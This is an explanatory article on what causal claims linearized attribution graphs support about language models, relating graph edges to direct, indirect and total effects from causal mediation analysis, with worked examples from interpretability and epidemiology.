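# When linearized attribution graphs license causal claims about model behaviour

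## What an attribution graph is and what people claim from it

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model reached one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, concept-like units active inside the model, and the candidate next words. Each edge has a number measuring how much one node contributed to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside neural networks, use these graphs to explain particular answers and to draw causal conclusions, for example that a model answered "basketball" because it had identified a basketball player. That conclusion is about the model, but the graph describes a simplified copy in which some parts are approximated and others are held fixed. How well the graph supports conclusions about the model depends on how researchers build the copy.

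### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, we can split the sum into the starting vector and the outputs of all the earlier layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to write the model's final scores as a sum over its components. These scores, called logits, include one for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts them into probabilities for the next token.

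Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head has two separable parts. The QK (query-key) part compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and earlier ones to produce the attention pattern, a set of weights that sum to one. The OV (output-value) part multiplies each of those vectors by a fixed matrix, and the head sums the results, weighted by the attention pattern. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The QK part matches the second "Aunt" to the first and so directs attention to the word after the first, and the OV part carries "Sally" forward. Once the pattern is given, the OV step is plain matrix multiplication. Computing the pattern is more complicated because it involves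 products of two vectors and a function that turns the results into proportions.

MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. An MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get thousands of intermediate numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are the layer's neurons.

A normalization step before each attention and MLP layer divides the vector by a measure of its size. This couples the components of the stream, so if one grows, the share of all the others shrinks. Ferrando and colleagues point out that if the denominator is held constant, the step reduces to a multiplication plus a constant.

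### From neurons to features

Most neurons make poor nodes for a diagram because they are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network to re-express the model's activity in a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Features often correspond to a recognisable concept. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a feature in the small model GPT-2 for which the strongest input tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". It appears to respond to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

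An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, finds features by reconstructing the model's activity at one place from that same activity. This gives a vocabulary for what is present at that place, but no clean way through an MLP layer. Each autoencoder feature is a mixture of very many neurons, every one with its own nonlinearity, so the connection between a feature before the MLP and a feature after it changes from input to input. A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the layer. It takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

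z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

predicted output = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the list of feature activations, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly it responds to x, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The input to the ReLU is the feature's preactivation. Training penalises both reconstruction error and feature activity, so most entries of z are zero.

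Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoder features are harder to interpret than sparse autoencoder features. They mixed 50 random features of each kind, all from the same layer of a 410-million-parameter model, and judged each without knowing which kind it was. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable. The sample is small and the judges invented the method, but the results show no sign that transcoder features are harder to interpret.

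The best-known attribution graphs use a variant called the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This collapses runs of near-identical features in successive layers into one, which shortens the graphs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features were active per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku.

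*ADAG* (2026), which builds and describes attribution graphs automatically, still uses MLP neurons as nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues themselves acknowledge that neurons can yield useful insights.

### The local replacement model

The original language model is called the underlying model. Replacing its MLP layers with transcoder features gives the replacement model, which runs on any prompt but drifts from the underlying model as errors accumulate from layer to layer. Even with the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the underlying model's on only about half of a set of test prompts.

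To match the underlying model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate model for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the underlying model on the prompt and record its internal values. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values, so that these cannot respond to any later change.

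| Part of the underlying model | In the local replacement model | Can it respond to a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Additions to the residual stream | Kept | Yes |
| OV part of attention heads | Kept | Yes |
| QK part (the attention pattern) | Constant from the original run | No |
| Normalization denominators | Constants from the original run | No |
| MLP layers | Transcoder features | Yes, subject to each feature's threshold |
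| What the transcoder failed to reconstruct | Constant from the original run | No |

The local replacement model matches the underlying model's outputs exactly on its own prompt because the correction constants guarantee it. They would do so even for a badly trained transcoder, though they would be larger, so the match doesn't show that the transcoder is well trained. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

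Freezing the attention weights and normalization denominators makes the effects of earlier features on a later one add exactly. Each source feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. On the way to the target, OV matrices may multiply that vector, frozen attention weights scale it by a constant, and frozen denominators divide it by another. The target's encoder vector then turns the result into a single number. Every step only adds or multiplies by constants, so the target's preactivation is, apart from fixed bias terms, a sum with one term per source. Those terms are the edges of the graph. If the attention pattern could change, a source feature could also affect how much of its own signal the head passes on, and the preactivation would no longer be such a sum. An edge can therefore show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the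 head moved it.

The sum holds only for the preactivation. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating diffusion models, decomposes the preactivation for this reason and notes that it stays informative when the feature is off. If two sources contribute +4 and −5, the preactivation is −1 and the activation is zero. Removing the second source raises the preactivation by 5 but the activation by only 4.

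The finished graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the output logits, and error nodes. An error node represents one of the correction constants and has only outgoing edges, so tracing back through the graph stops there. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. They then group related features by hand into "supernodes" and label them. Papers usually show this pruned and grouped version instead of the full computed graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to group and label the features, but its pipeline does not use the attribution flow between the features it groups.

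### From 2024 to 2026

Two groups reached the core idea within weeks of each other in 2024. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that OV parts and transcoders together form a strictly linear graph once attention is fixed, and proposed a second pass to explain the attention. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that an edge between two features at the same position splits into the first feature's activation, which depends on the prompt, and a connection strength that is the same for every prompt. Both groups worked on small models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters.

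In March 2025 Anthropic published the circuit tracing method and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper's case studies include a two-step factual question and the planning of rhymes. The open library circuit-tracer followed two months later. Anthropic credits it to participants in its Fellows program working with Decode Research (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues report in *circuit-tracer* (2025) that the library handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools, and needs only one prompt. Anyone can also make a graph through a web page, without writing code.

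Researchers put attribution graphs to many more uses in 2026. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) traces how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" before a noun they have not yet produced. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a model that takes images as well as text. *CodeCircuit* (2026) tries to infer from the graph whether code written by a model is correct, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compares graphs with the reasoning a model writes out. Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs as a practical tool in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, a commercially released model. In several of these cases people want to act on what the graph shows, which makes misreading it more serious.

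Papers in this literature differ in how strongly they word their causal claims. Lindsey and colleagues call their graphs hypotheses about the underlying model. They say that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. Hanna and Ameisen call their edge values exact, but "conditional on the model's attention patterns and layer normalization denominators". The paper on unfaithful reasoning defines edges as "causal contributions between nodes". Yang and colleagues make the strongest claim, that their experiments prove the circuits "causal and controllable". But they ran those experiments on the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, so the results are direct evidence about the replacement model and only indirect evidence about the original.

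### One graph and four claims

These papers all describe the same kind of object, but they use "causal" in several senses. An example helps to separate them. Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model predicts "basketball" with 65% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues published the graph, and the prompt has become a common example; the paper on the circuit-tracer library uses it in its sample code.

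Two main paths lead to the answer. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport", passes through features for sport and features that promote saying the name of a sport, and raises the logits of basketball, football and other sports alike. This path roughly determines that the answer is a sport. The other, which roughly determines which sport, starts at a supernode for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and passes through features related to basketball, which raise the "basketball" logit and lower the "football" logit.

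The Michael Jordan features and a group labelled "sport/game of" also have direct edges to the "basketball" logit, so attention heads carry their output to the end of the prompt with no other feature in between. The groups are more mixed than their labels suggest. The Michael Jordan supernode contains features for the name "Michael", features for other celebrities, and some polysemantic features, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

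A reader with this graph in hand might draw any of four conclusions, each of which asks for more than the one before.

1. *In the local replacement model for this prompt, the Michael Jordan features contribute positively to the basketball features, and these contribute positively to the "basketball" logit.* This is a reading of the graph, and the construction makes it true. It can still mislead if a label is wrong or if pruning has removed something that mattered, but no experiment on the underlying model could refute it, because it is not about the underlying model.

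2. *In the underlying model, on this prompt, suppressing the Michael Jordan features would lower the "basketball" logit.* The claim is now about one feature, or one group of features, in a system where attention patterns, normalization and the real MLP layers all respond to the change. Those responses could strengthen the effect that the graph suggests, or cancel it. Someone has to intervene on the underlying model to find out.

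3. *In the underlying model, on this prompt, that effect travels through the basketball features.* Claim 2 could hold while this one fails. The effect might run mainly along the direct edge to the logit, or through something that the transcoder never captured, and an experiment that records only the final answer cannot tell these routes apart. Hanna and Ameisen met the same difficulty with "a" and "an": a feature for "accountant" might raise "an" directly, or might do so by way of features that promote the article. They needed a separate experiment to decide.

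4. *The underlying model answers other prompts of this kind in the same way.* "This kind" might mean other athletes, other wordings of the question, or factual recall in general, and the claim grows with each. The graph contains the attention patterns and error constants of a single run, so it has no direct bearing on any other. Lindsey and colleagues call their own case studies existence proofs. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond the examples they examined, and say they cannot guarantee it.

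## Stating the claim as a direct, indirect or total effect

Conclusion 2 concerns the total effect of suppressing the Michael Jordan features, and conclusion 3 concerns the part of that effect that passes through the basketball features. Causal mediation analysis is the statistical method for making this distinction. It splits the effect of a cause into an indirect part, which passes through an intermediate variable called the mediator, and a direct part, which does not. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) began the formal study of the subject in epidemiology. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) then gave definitions that also hold for nonlinear models, such as language models.

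### The five effects

Pearl's running example is a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, and aspirin may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug is the cause, aspirin intake is the mediator and recovery is the outcome.

Let 1 stand for taking the drug and 0 for not taking it, the reference condition. M(1) is the amount of aspirin a patient would take with the drug, and M(0) is the amount the same patient would take without it. Y(x, m) is the patient's outcome under treatment x and aspirin dose m. This notation can also describe combinations that never occur by themselves. For example, in Y(1, M(0)), which statisticians call a nested counterfactual, the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.

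| Effect | Definition | In the drug example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | Give the drug and let aspirin intake follow |
| Controlled direct, at dose m | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | Give the drug while fixing aspirin at dose m |
| Natural direct | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | Give the drug but keep aspirin at its no-drug level |
| Natural indirect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | Withhold the drug but give the aspirin it would have led to |

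These are effects for one patient, and averaging them gives the effects for a population.

The two direct effects suit different purposes. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin during treatment needs the controlled direct effect at each aspirin dose under consideration. A manufacturer that wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused the headache needs the natural direct effect, because patients would still take aspirin for other reasons and in differing amounts. The two effects can differ, as in Pearl's example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. The controlled direct effect is not zero when aspirin is fixed at an adequate dose.

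There is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing the mediator blocks the indirect route, but the direct route has no variable that could be fixed to block it. Pearl's solution was to hold the cause constant and change only the mediator.

Path-specific effects generalise direct and indirect effects. We choose a set of edges in the causal diagram and let the change pass along them. Along every other edge, the receiving variable gets the value its input had under the reference. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and everything except the headaches affects survival directly. Suppose we want the effect of AZT on survival with antibiotic use held at its no-AZT level. Pneumonia must then pass the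 value it has with AZT to survival, and the value it has without AZT to antibiotic use. Such forks are common in attribution graphs, because a feature usually has edges to many later features and a claim about one path singles out one of those edges.

### When the parts add up to the total

A cause and a mediator that can each take an old or a new value give four outcomes. The total effect is the difference between the outcome with both old and the outcome with both new, and we can cover that distance in two steps, changing the cause first:

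TE = [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

The first bracket is the natural direct effect. The second moves the mediator with the cause already changed, so it differs from the natural indirect effect in the table, which keeps the cause at its reference. It is the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from drug to no drug, with its sign flipped. Hence Pearl's theorem:

TE(0→1) = NDE(0→1) − NIE(1→0)

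This holds in any model. The more tempting formula adds the direct and indirect effects taken from the same reference, and in general it leaves a remainder:

TE − NDE − NIE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0))

That remainder is the interaction. It is zero when changing the mediator has the same effect whether or not the cause has changed, as in a linear model, where reversing a change reverses its effect. For Pearl's patient, by contrast, if aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, both natural effects are zero and the whole benefit of treatment comes from the interaction.

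Researchers use "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Robins and Greenland originally used the terms "pure direct effect" and "total indirect effect", and those two always sum to the total effect. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) likewise measures the natural indirect effect with the treatment given, and notes that it could also be defined with the treatment withheld. Because the definitions differ, the following two positions are compatible. In *A complete graphical criterion for the adjustment formula in mediation analysis*, Shpitser and VanderWeele (2011) say that natural effects decompose a total effect even when there are interactions. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) need a no-interaction condition because they keep the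 cause at its reference.

Some work on neural networks gets this wrong. *CausalPrune* (2026), a method for making vision-language models cheaper to run, defines both effects from the same reference and derives their sum from an independence assumption. That assumption helps estimate the effects from data but does not remove an interaction. Mechanistic Validity's *Do-Calculus Mediation (NDE / NIE)*, an online guide for interpretability researchers, gives the same sum without any condition.

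Computing the indirect effect as the total minus the direct effect guarantees that the two add up to the total, but it counts the whole interaction as indirect. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) openly uses this method for AI agents. It measures the direct effect of one step by keeping all later steps as they originally were. An earlier version of the paper reported, as a check, that the parts summed to the total to within 5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷. The new version withdraws that figure because the code had computed one part by subtraction, so the check tested only the computer's arithmetic.

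### What it takes to estimate these effects from data

Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)) in a patient, because a patient who takes the drug also takes the aspirin that the drug leads them to take. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient spends time both on and off the drug, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. They also showed that adjusting for the intermediate variable, the most common method at the time, can give biased estimates.

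Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, state a sufficient set of assumptions under the name sequential ignorability. In plain terms:

- The cause and the outcome have no unmeasured common cause.
- The cause and the mediator have no unmeasured common cause.
- The mediator and the outcome have no unmeasured common cause.
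- No common cause of the mediator and the outcome, measured or not, is itself affected by the cause.

Randomising the drug takes care of the first two but not the third, and *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) points out that no randomised experiment can enforce the part of the assumption that concerns the mediator. Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment that randomly assigned 136 students to one of two television news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally, one framing it as a free speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order story raised the importance students gave to public order and seemed to lower their tolerance for the Klan (by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.34). These results don't establish that the first change produced the second, because the experimenters randomised the stories and not the attitudes,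 and a student's political ideology could influence both attitudes.

The fourth condition is the strangest because measuring the variable that violates it does not help. Suppose the drug disturbs sleep, and poor sleep both leads patients to take aspirin and slows recovery. To work out Y(1, M(0)), we need the patient's sleep with the drug, for its effect on recovery, and the same patient's sleep without the drug, for its effect on aspirin use. No experiment shows how the two are related within one person. This is the AZT problem again, and later authors call such a variable a "recanting witness". Imai and colleagues note that the problem can be avoided by assuming the drug's controlled direct effect is the same at every level of the mediator, but many applications violate that assumption.

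Some statisticians distrust natural effects altogether. The main objection in a review by Naimi and colleagues (2014) is that the definitions combine events from two worlds that never coexist. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) rebuilds the theory without nested counterfactuals, so that future trials could in principle test every claim.

### Multiplying coefficients along a path

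In practice, most social scientists have assumed linear equations:

M = a + bX + noise

Y = c + dX + gM + noise

Here b is the effect of the drug on aspirin intake and g is the effect of aspirin on recovery. The drug's direct effect on recovery is d, its indirect effect through aspirin is bg, and its total effect is d + bg. An attribution graph treats a path in much the same way, by multiplying the numbers along it.

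Imai and colleagues proved that the product equals the average natural indirect effect if sequential ignorability holds and the equations are correct, which requires that X and M do not interact. If the second equation also contains a term kXM, the indirect effect is bg with the drug withheld and b(g + k) with the drug given. The direct and indirect effects taken from the no-drug reference then add up to the total effect minus bk. In one simulation by Imai and colleagues, the average indirect effect was 0.675 without treatment and 4.03 with it.

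Even without an interaction, the product can misstate the indirect effect if the coefficients vary from person to person. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) explains that the average of a product is not the product of the averages. If the patients who get the worst headaches are also the ones whom aspirin helps most, multiplying the two averages understates the indirect effect. Averaging edges over many prompts and then multiplying them can cause the same kind of error.

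Imai and colleagues also reject the old rule that a study must find a total effect before looking for mediation, because direct and indirect effects can cancel. In Pearl's example, a contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. Likewise, if an intervention leaves a language model's answer unchanged, the path in question may still have an effect.

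### A mediator that nobody measured

An unmeasured mediator does not by itself bias the split between direct and indirect effects. Suppose the drug also lowers blood pressure, which helps recovery, but nobody recorded blood pressure. If blood pressure does not affect aspirin intake, its contribution correctly appears in the direct effect, because "direct" only means "not through the mediator under study". *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) gives an example in which the natural direct effect is well defined as the effect that avoids one variable while still passing through another.

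Bias arises when the unmeasured mediator also influences the measured one. Disturbed sleep, for example, would lead patients to take more aspirin and recover more slowly, so a comparison of high and low aspirin users would wrongly attribute the effect of disturbed sleep to the aspirin.

What counts as direct depends on which mediator we choose. Imai and colleagues mention a flu vaccine for which a virologist would choose antibodies as the mediator, while a social scientist might choose the parents' signing of a form that lists the risks. In attribution graphs, only other features count as mediators. Hanna and Ameisen call an edge a direct effect even when the signal passes through the OV matrices of attention heads. An experiment on the underlying model uses a different convention. If it finds that the Michael Jordan features affect the "basketball" logit without going through the basketball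 features, this does not confirm the direct edge in the graph, because the experiment would also count an effect as direct if it ran through something the transcoder failed to capture.

### Running the counterfactuals in a neural network

The estimation problem disappears in a language model. The same prompt always produces the same logits (up to rounding), and a researcher can rerun it while overwriting any internal value. Four runs are enough:

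1. Run the reference prompt and record M(0) and Y(0, M(0)).
2. Run the changed prompt and record M(1) and Y(1, M(1)).
3. Run the changed prompt again, overwriting the mediator with M(0). This gives Y(1, M(0)).
4. Run the reference prompt again, overwriting the mediator with M(1). This gives Y(0, M(1)).

Interventions that overwrite the mediator yield the total effect, the natural direct and indirect effects, and the interaction. They require no assumptions about confounding because they cut the mediator off from whatever would normally determine it. A recanting witness is not an obstacle either, because researchers can send a component's new value along one edge and its old value along another, a procedure known as path patching.

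A researcher "sets" a transcoder feature in an attribution graph by adding or subtracting a multiple of its decoder vector, and the causal claim is then about the effect of that edit. The researcher cannot set the feature directly because, unlike a neuron or an attention weight, it is not part of the underlying model.

The claim must also name the cause, because one run can measure the effects of two different causes. Run 4 measures the indirect effect of the prompt change through the mediator. It also measures the total effect of the mediator on the output, since everything after the mediator can change in response. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) lists activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention as other names for the indirect effect.

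Conclusion 2 is about the total effect of the Michael Jordan features on the logit. In conclusion 3, those features are still the cause, and the basketball features are the mediator. The experiment that tests conclusion 3 leaves the Michael Jordan features unchanged and sets the basketball features to the values they take when the Michael Jordan features are suppressed. If suppressing the Michael Jordan features lowers the logit a great deal but this second experiment barely changes it, conclusion 2 holds and conclusion 3 is doubtful.

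### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues were the first to apply this framework to a transformer language model. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and defined the outcome as the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". For this prompt the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed them to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Over 2,873 prompts built from 169 professions, the average total effect was 112.3 in GPT2-small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training.

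They then looked for the mediators and found that setting about 4% of the neurons to the values they took under the changed prompt had as much effect as setting all of them. To test attention, they used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he". Overwriting the attention weights of 10 heads had as much effect as overwriting those of all 144. In every GPT-2 model but the smallest, the attention weights carried more than half of the total effect. An attribution graph freezes these weights, so a graph of one of these prompts would leave out the main route by which the pronoun affected the answer.

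The attention effects were nearly additive. The indirect effects of single heads summed to within about 11% of their joint effect, and the direct and indirect effects together roughly equalled the total effect. This surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is so nonlinear. They traced it to a no-interaction condition that happened to hold approximately in their data. The neuron effects were far from additive. In GPT2-small, the indirect effects of individual neurons summed to 4.0, while their joint indirect effect was 112.3.

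Vig and colleagues read this gap as synergy between neurons. Some of it may come from measuring effects as a ratio of probabilities. A ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio, and many small ones can produce a very large ratio. Vig and colleagues report that their findings are robust to the choice of metric, but the size of an interaction always depends on the scale. Because attribution graphs end at logits, someone who tests a graph by measuring probabilities may find interactions that the logits don't have, or miss some that they do.

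### Choosing what to replace the mediator with

In the drug example, the obvious reference is no drug. A feature or an attention head has several possible references, and each gives a different effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave this choice implicit.

The simplest replacement value is zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that zero is an arbitrary value for a model component, with no reason to think it neutral. An attention head almost never outputs a vector of zeros, so zeroing one gives the later layers an input that did not occur in training. The objection is weaker for transcoder features, which are off on most inputs, but switching off a group of them at once may still produce a state the model would never reach by itself.

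Another option is the component's mean over some set of prompts, and a third is its value on one other prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller et al., 2024) explains that, unlike zero, these two replacements remove only the information that varies across the chosen prompts and keep whatever the prompts have in common. Suppose we replace the Michael Jordan features with their values on the same sentence about Serena Williams. If features for celebrities in general are active on both prompts, they barely change, and the experiment measures what is particular to Jordan. Setting the same group to zero removes the celebrity features too. A small effect in the first experiment and a large one in the second would not conflict, because the two experiments measure different things.

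Using means also has problems. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that in a nonlinear model, inserting the average activation can have a very different effect from inserting many different activations and averaging their effects. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, found a subtler problem when they computed a separate mean for each position in the text. At the last position of the longest prompt in a dataset, there is only one prompt to average over, so the mean is that prompt's own value and substituting it removes nothing.

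The measured effect also depends on the direction of the replacement. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes putting corrupted values into a clean run, which shows what breaks the behaviour, from the reverse, which shows what restores it. The two can give different results when components are redundant. If several components each carry enough information to produce the answer, restoring any one of them brings the answer back, but removing any one leaves the answer intact. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model, comparing patched activations with edited weights, and concludes that neither measurement bounds the other without further assumptions. In the terms used above, the mediator interacts with the rest of the model, because the effect of changing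 it depends on the state of everything else.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much these choices matter. The effect of a component can be computed exactly for a fixed prompt and a fixed replacement, but in GPT2-small the effect of a typical edge varied across prompts for the same task, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. They also used a fast approximation to these effects to search for circuits, the subsets of components that account for a behaviour, in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. On a task that requires naming a later year than the one in the prompt, they found a circuit of 28 edges when they replaced activations with means, and one of 16 when they used values from another prompt and kept everything else the same. The sensitivity to the replacement differed between tasks, and on subject–verb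 agreement the same switch changed the count only from 24 to 25.

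## What an edge and a path measure

An edge in an attribution graph measures a direct effect, and a path measures the product of the direct effects along it. Both are effects in the local replacement model. Using an edge to support conclusion 2, that suppressing the Michael Jordan features would lower the "basketball" logit, therefore requires inferring a total effect from a direct one, and the original model's behaviour from the replacement model's. The first inference can fail even with a perfect transcoder.

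### The edge formula

Take a source feature s and a target feature t in a later layer, at the same position in the prompt or a later one. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge between them as

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source's activation on this prompt. The weight w(s→t) is how much the target's preactivation would rise if the source's activation rose by one. The graph shows A, not w, so a weak connection from a very active feature can look the same as a strong connection from a barely active one.

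The weight combines the source's decoder vectors, the target's encoder vector and a matrix that carries one to the other:

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ e_t · (J_ℓ d_s,ℓ)

The vector d_s,ℓ is what the source adds to the MLP output of layer ℓ per unit of activation, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The Jacobian J_ℓ is a matrix of derivatives that converts a change in the residual stream at the source's position, after layer ℓ, into the resulting change at the target's position, where the target reads the stream. The sum covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads. With an ordinary transcoder, each feature writes to one layer, so the sum has a single term. Yang and colleagues use this form.

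A Jacobian normally includes every way in which an early change alters a later vector. This one treats the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators as constants (a "stop-gradient"), so it becomes a sum over routes:

J = Σ_p π_p

At each layer, a route p either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's OV matrix and by the attention weight between the two positions. The term π_p is the product of these steps.

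Suppose the source is at "Jordan", the target is at "of", and two attention layers with one head each lie between them. The signal can cross in either layer and stay in the residual stream through the other, or it can use both heads and travel by way of a token in between. The edge is the sum over all these routes, so it does not identify which head carried the signal, and routes with opposite signs can cancel.

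Computing an edge doesn't require listing the routes from source to target. Hanna and Ameisen describe placing the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads the residual stream, then running one backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients during training) with the frozen parts detached. This gives a gradient at each source's output. The edge weight is the dot product of that gradient and the source's decoder vector, multiplied by the source's activation. One backward pass gives every edge into one target, and a whole graph takes from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

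When the source of an edge is a token or error node, its embedding or error vector replaces the scaled decoder vector. When the target is a logit, Hanna and Ameisen use the token's output vector minus the average output vector of the vocabulary, so an edge into the "basketball" logit measures support for "basketball" relative to the average token. A feature that raised all logits equally would have an edge of zero.

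The edges into a target add up to its preactivation:

h_t = b_t + Σ_s A(s→t)

The term b_t collects the biases and other constants, which *DifFRACT* computes separately and leaves out of the graph. (Ameisen and colleagues print w in place of A in this sum, evidently by mistake, since weights alone don't reflect how active the sources are.) The equation holds for the unpruned graph. In a pruned graph, the remainder is the part of the preactivation that the visible edges don't explain.

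### An edge as a direct effect

If we set the source's activation to zero and keep every other feature, attention pattern and denominator at its observed value, only one term in the sum changes, and the target's preactivation falls by exactly A(s→t).

In mediation terms, an edge equals the direct effect of removing the source, with the sign flipped so that a drop in the target counts as positive. The cause is the source's activation, the reference condition is the original run, and the mediators are the features between source and target. Holding the mediators at their observed values gives a controlled direct effect. This is also the natural direct effect, because the mediators would have had those values without the removal.

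Another reason the two kinds of direct effect agree here is that the preactivation is a plain sum, so removing the source subtracts the same amount whatever values the other features have. The attention patterns and denominators, which are built into the weight w, are not additive in this way.

Running the same experiment on the underlying model, with attention patterns frozen and the MLP outputs in between held fixed, would give almost the same number, because the signal would travel through the same OV matrices and residual connections. This is why Ameisen and colleagues say that direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed" by such experiments. If the graph shows that A excites B, B excites C, and C raises a logit, then inhibiting A will lower B for the same reason, and the informative result is the effect on C and the logit.

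Whether an influence counts as direct also depends on the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and built one graph with per-layer transcoders and another with a cross-layer transcoder. The first graph contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. In the second, those features collapse into features in layer 1, whose edges reach further up, so the same influence becomes direct although the underlying model is the same.

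The reference value of zero matters too. If we lower the source to some other value a′ instead, the preactivation falls by

(a_s − a′) × w(s→t)

which is less than the edge whenever a′ is positive. The difference is large for a unit that is about equally active on all prompts of a kind. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. But replacing the 12 selected neurons with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their typical activation was 2.53, and it typically varied by only 0.12 from question to question.

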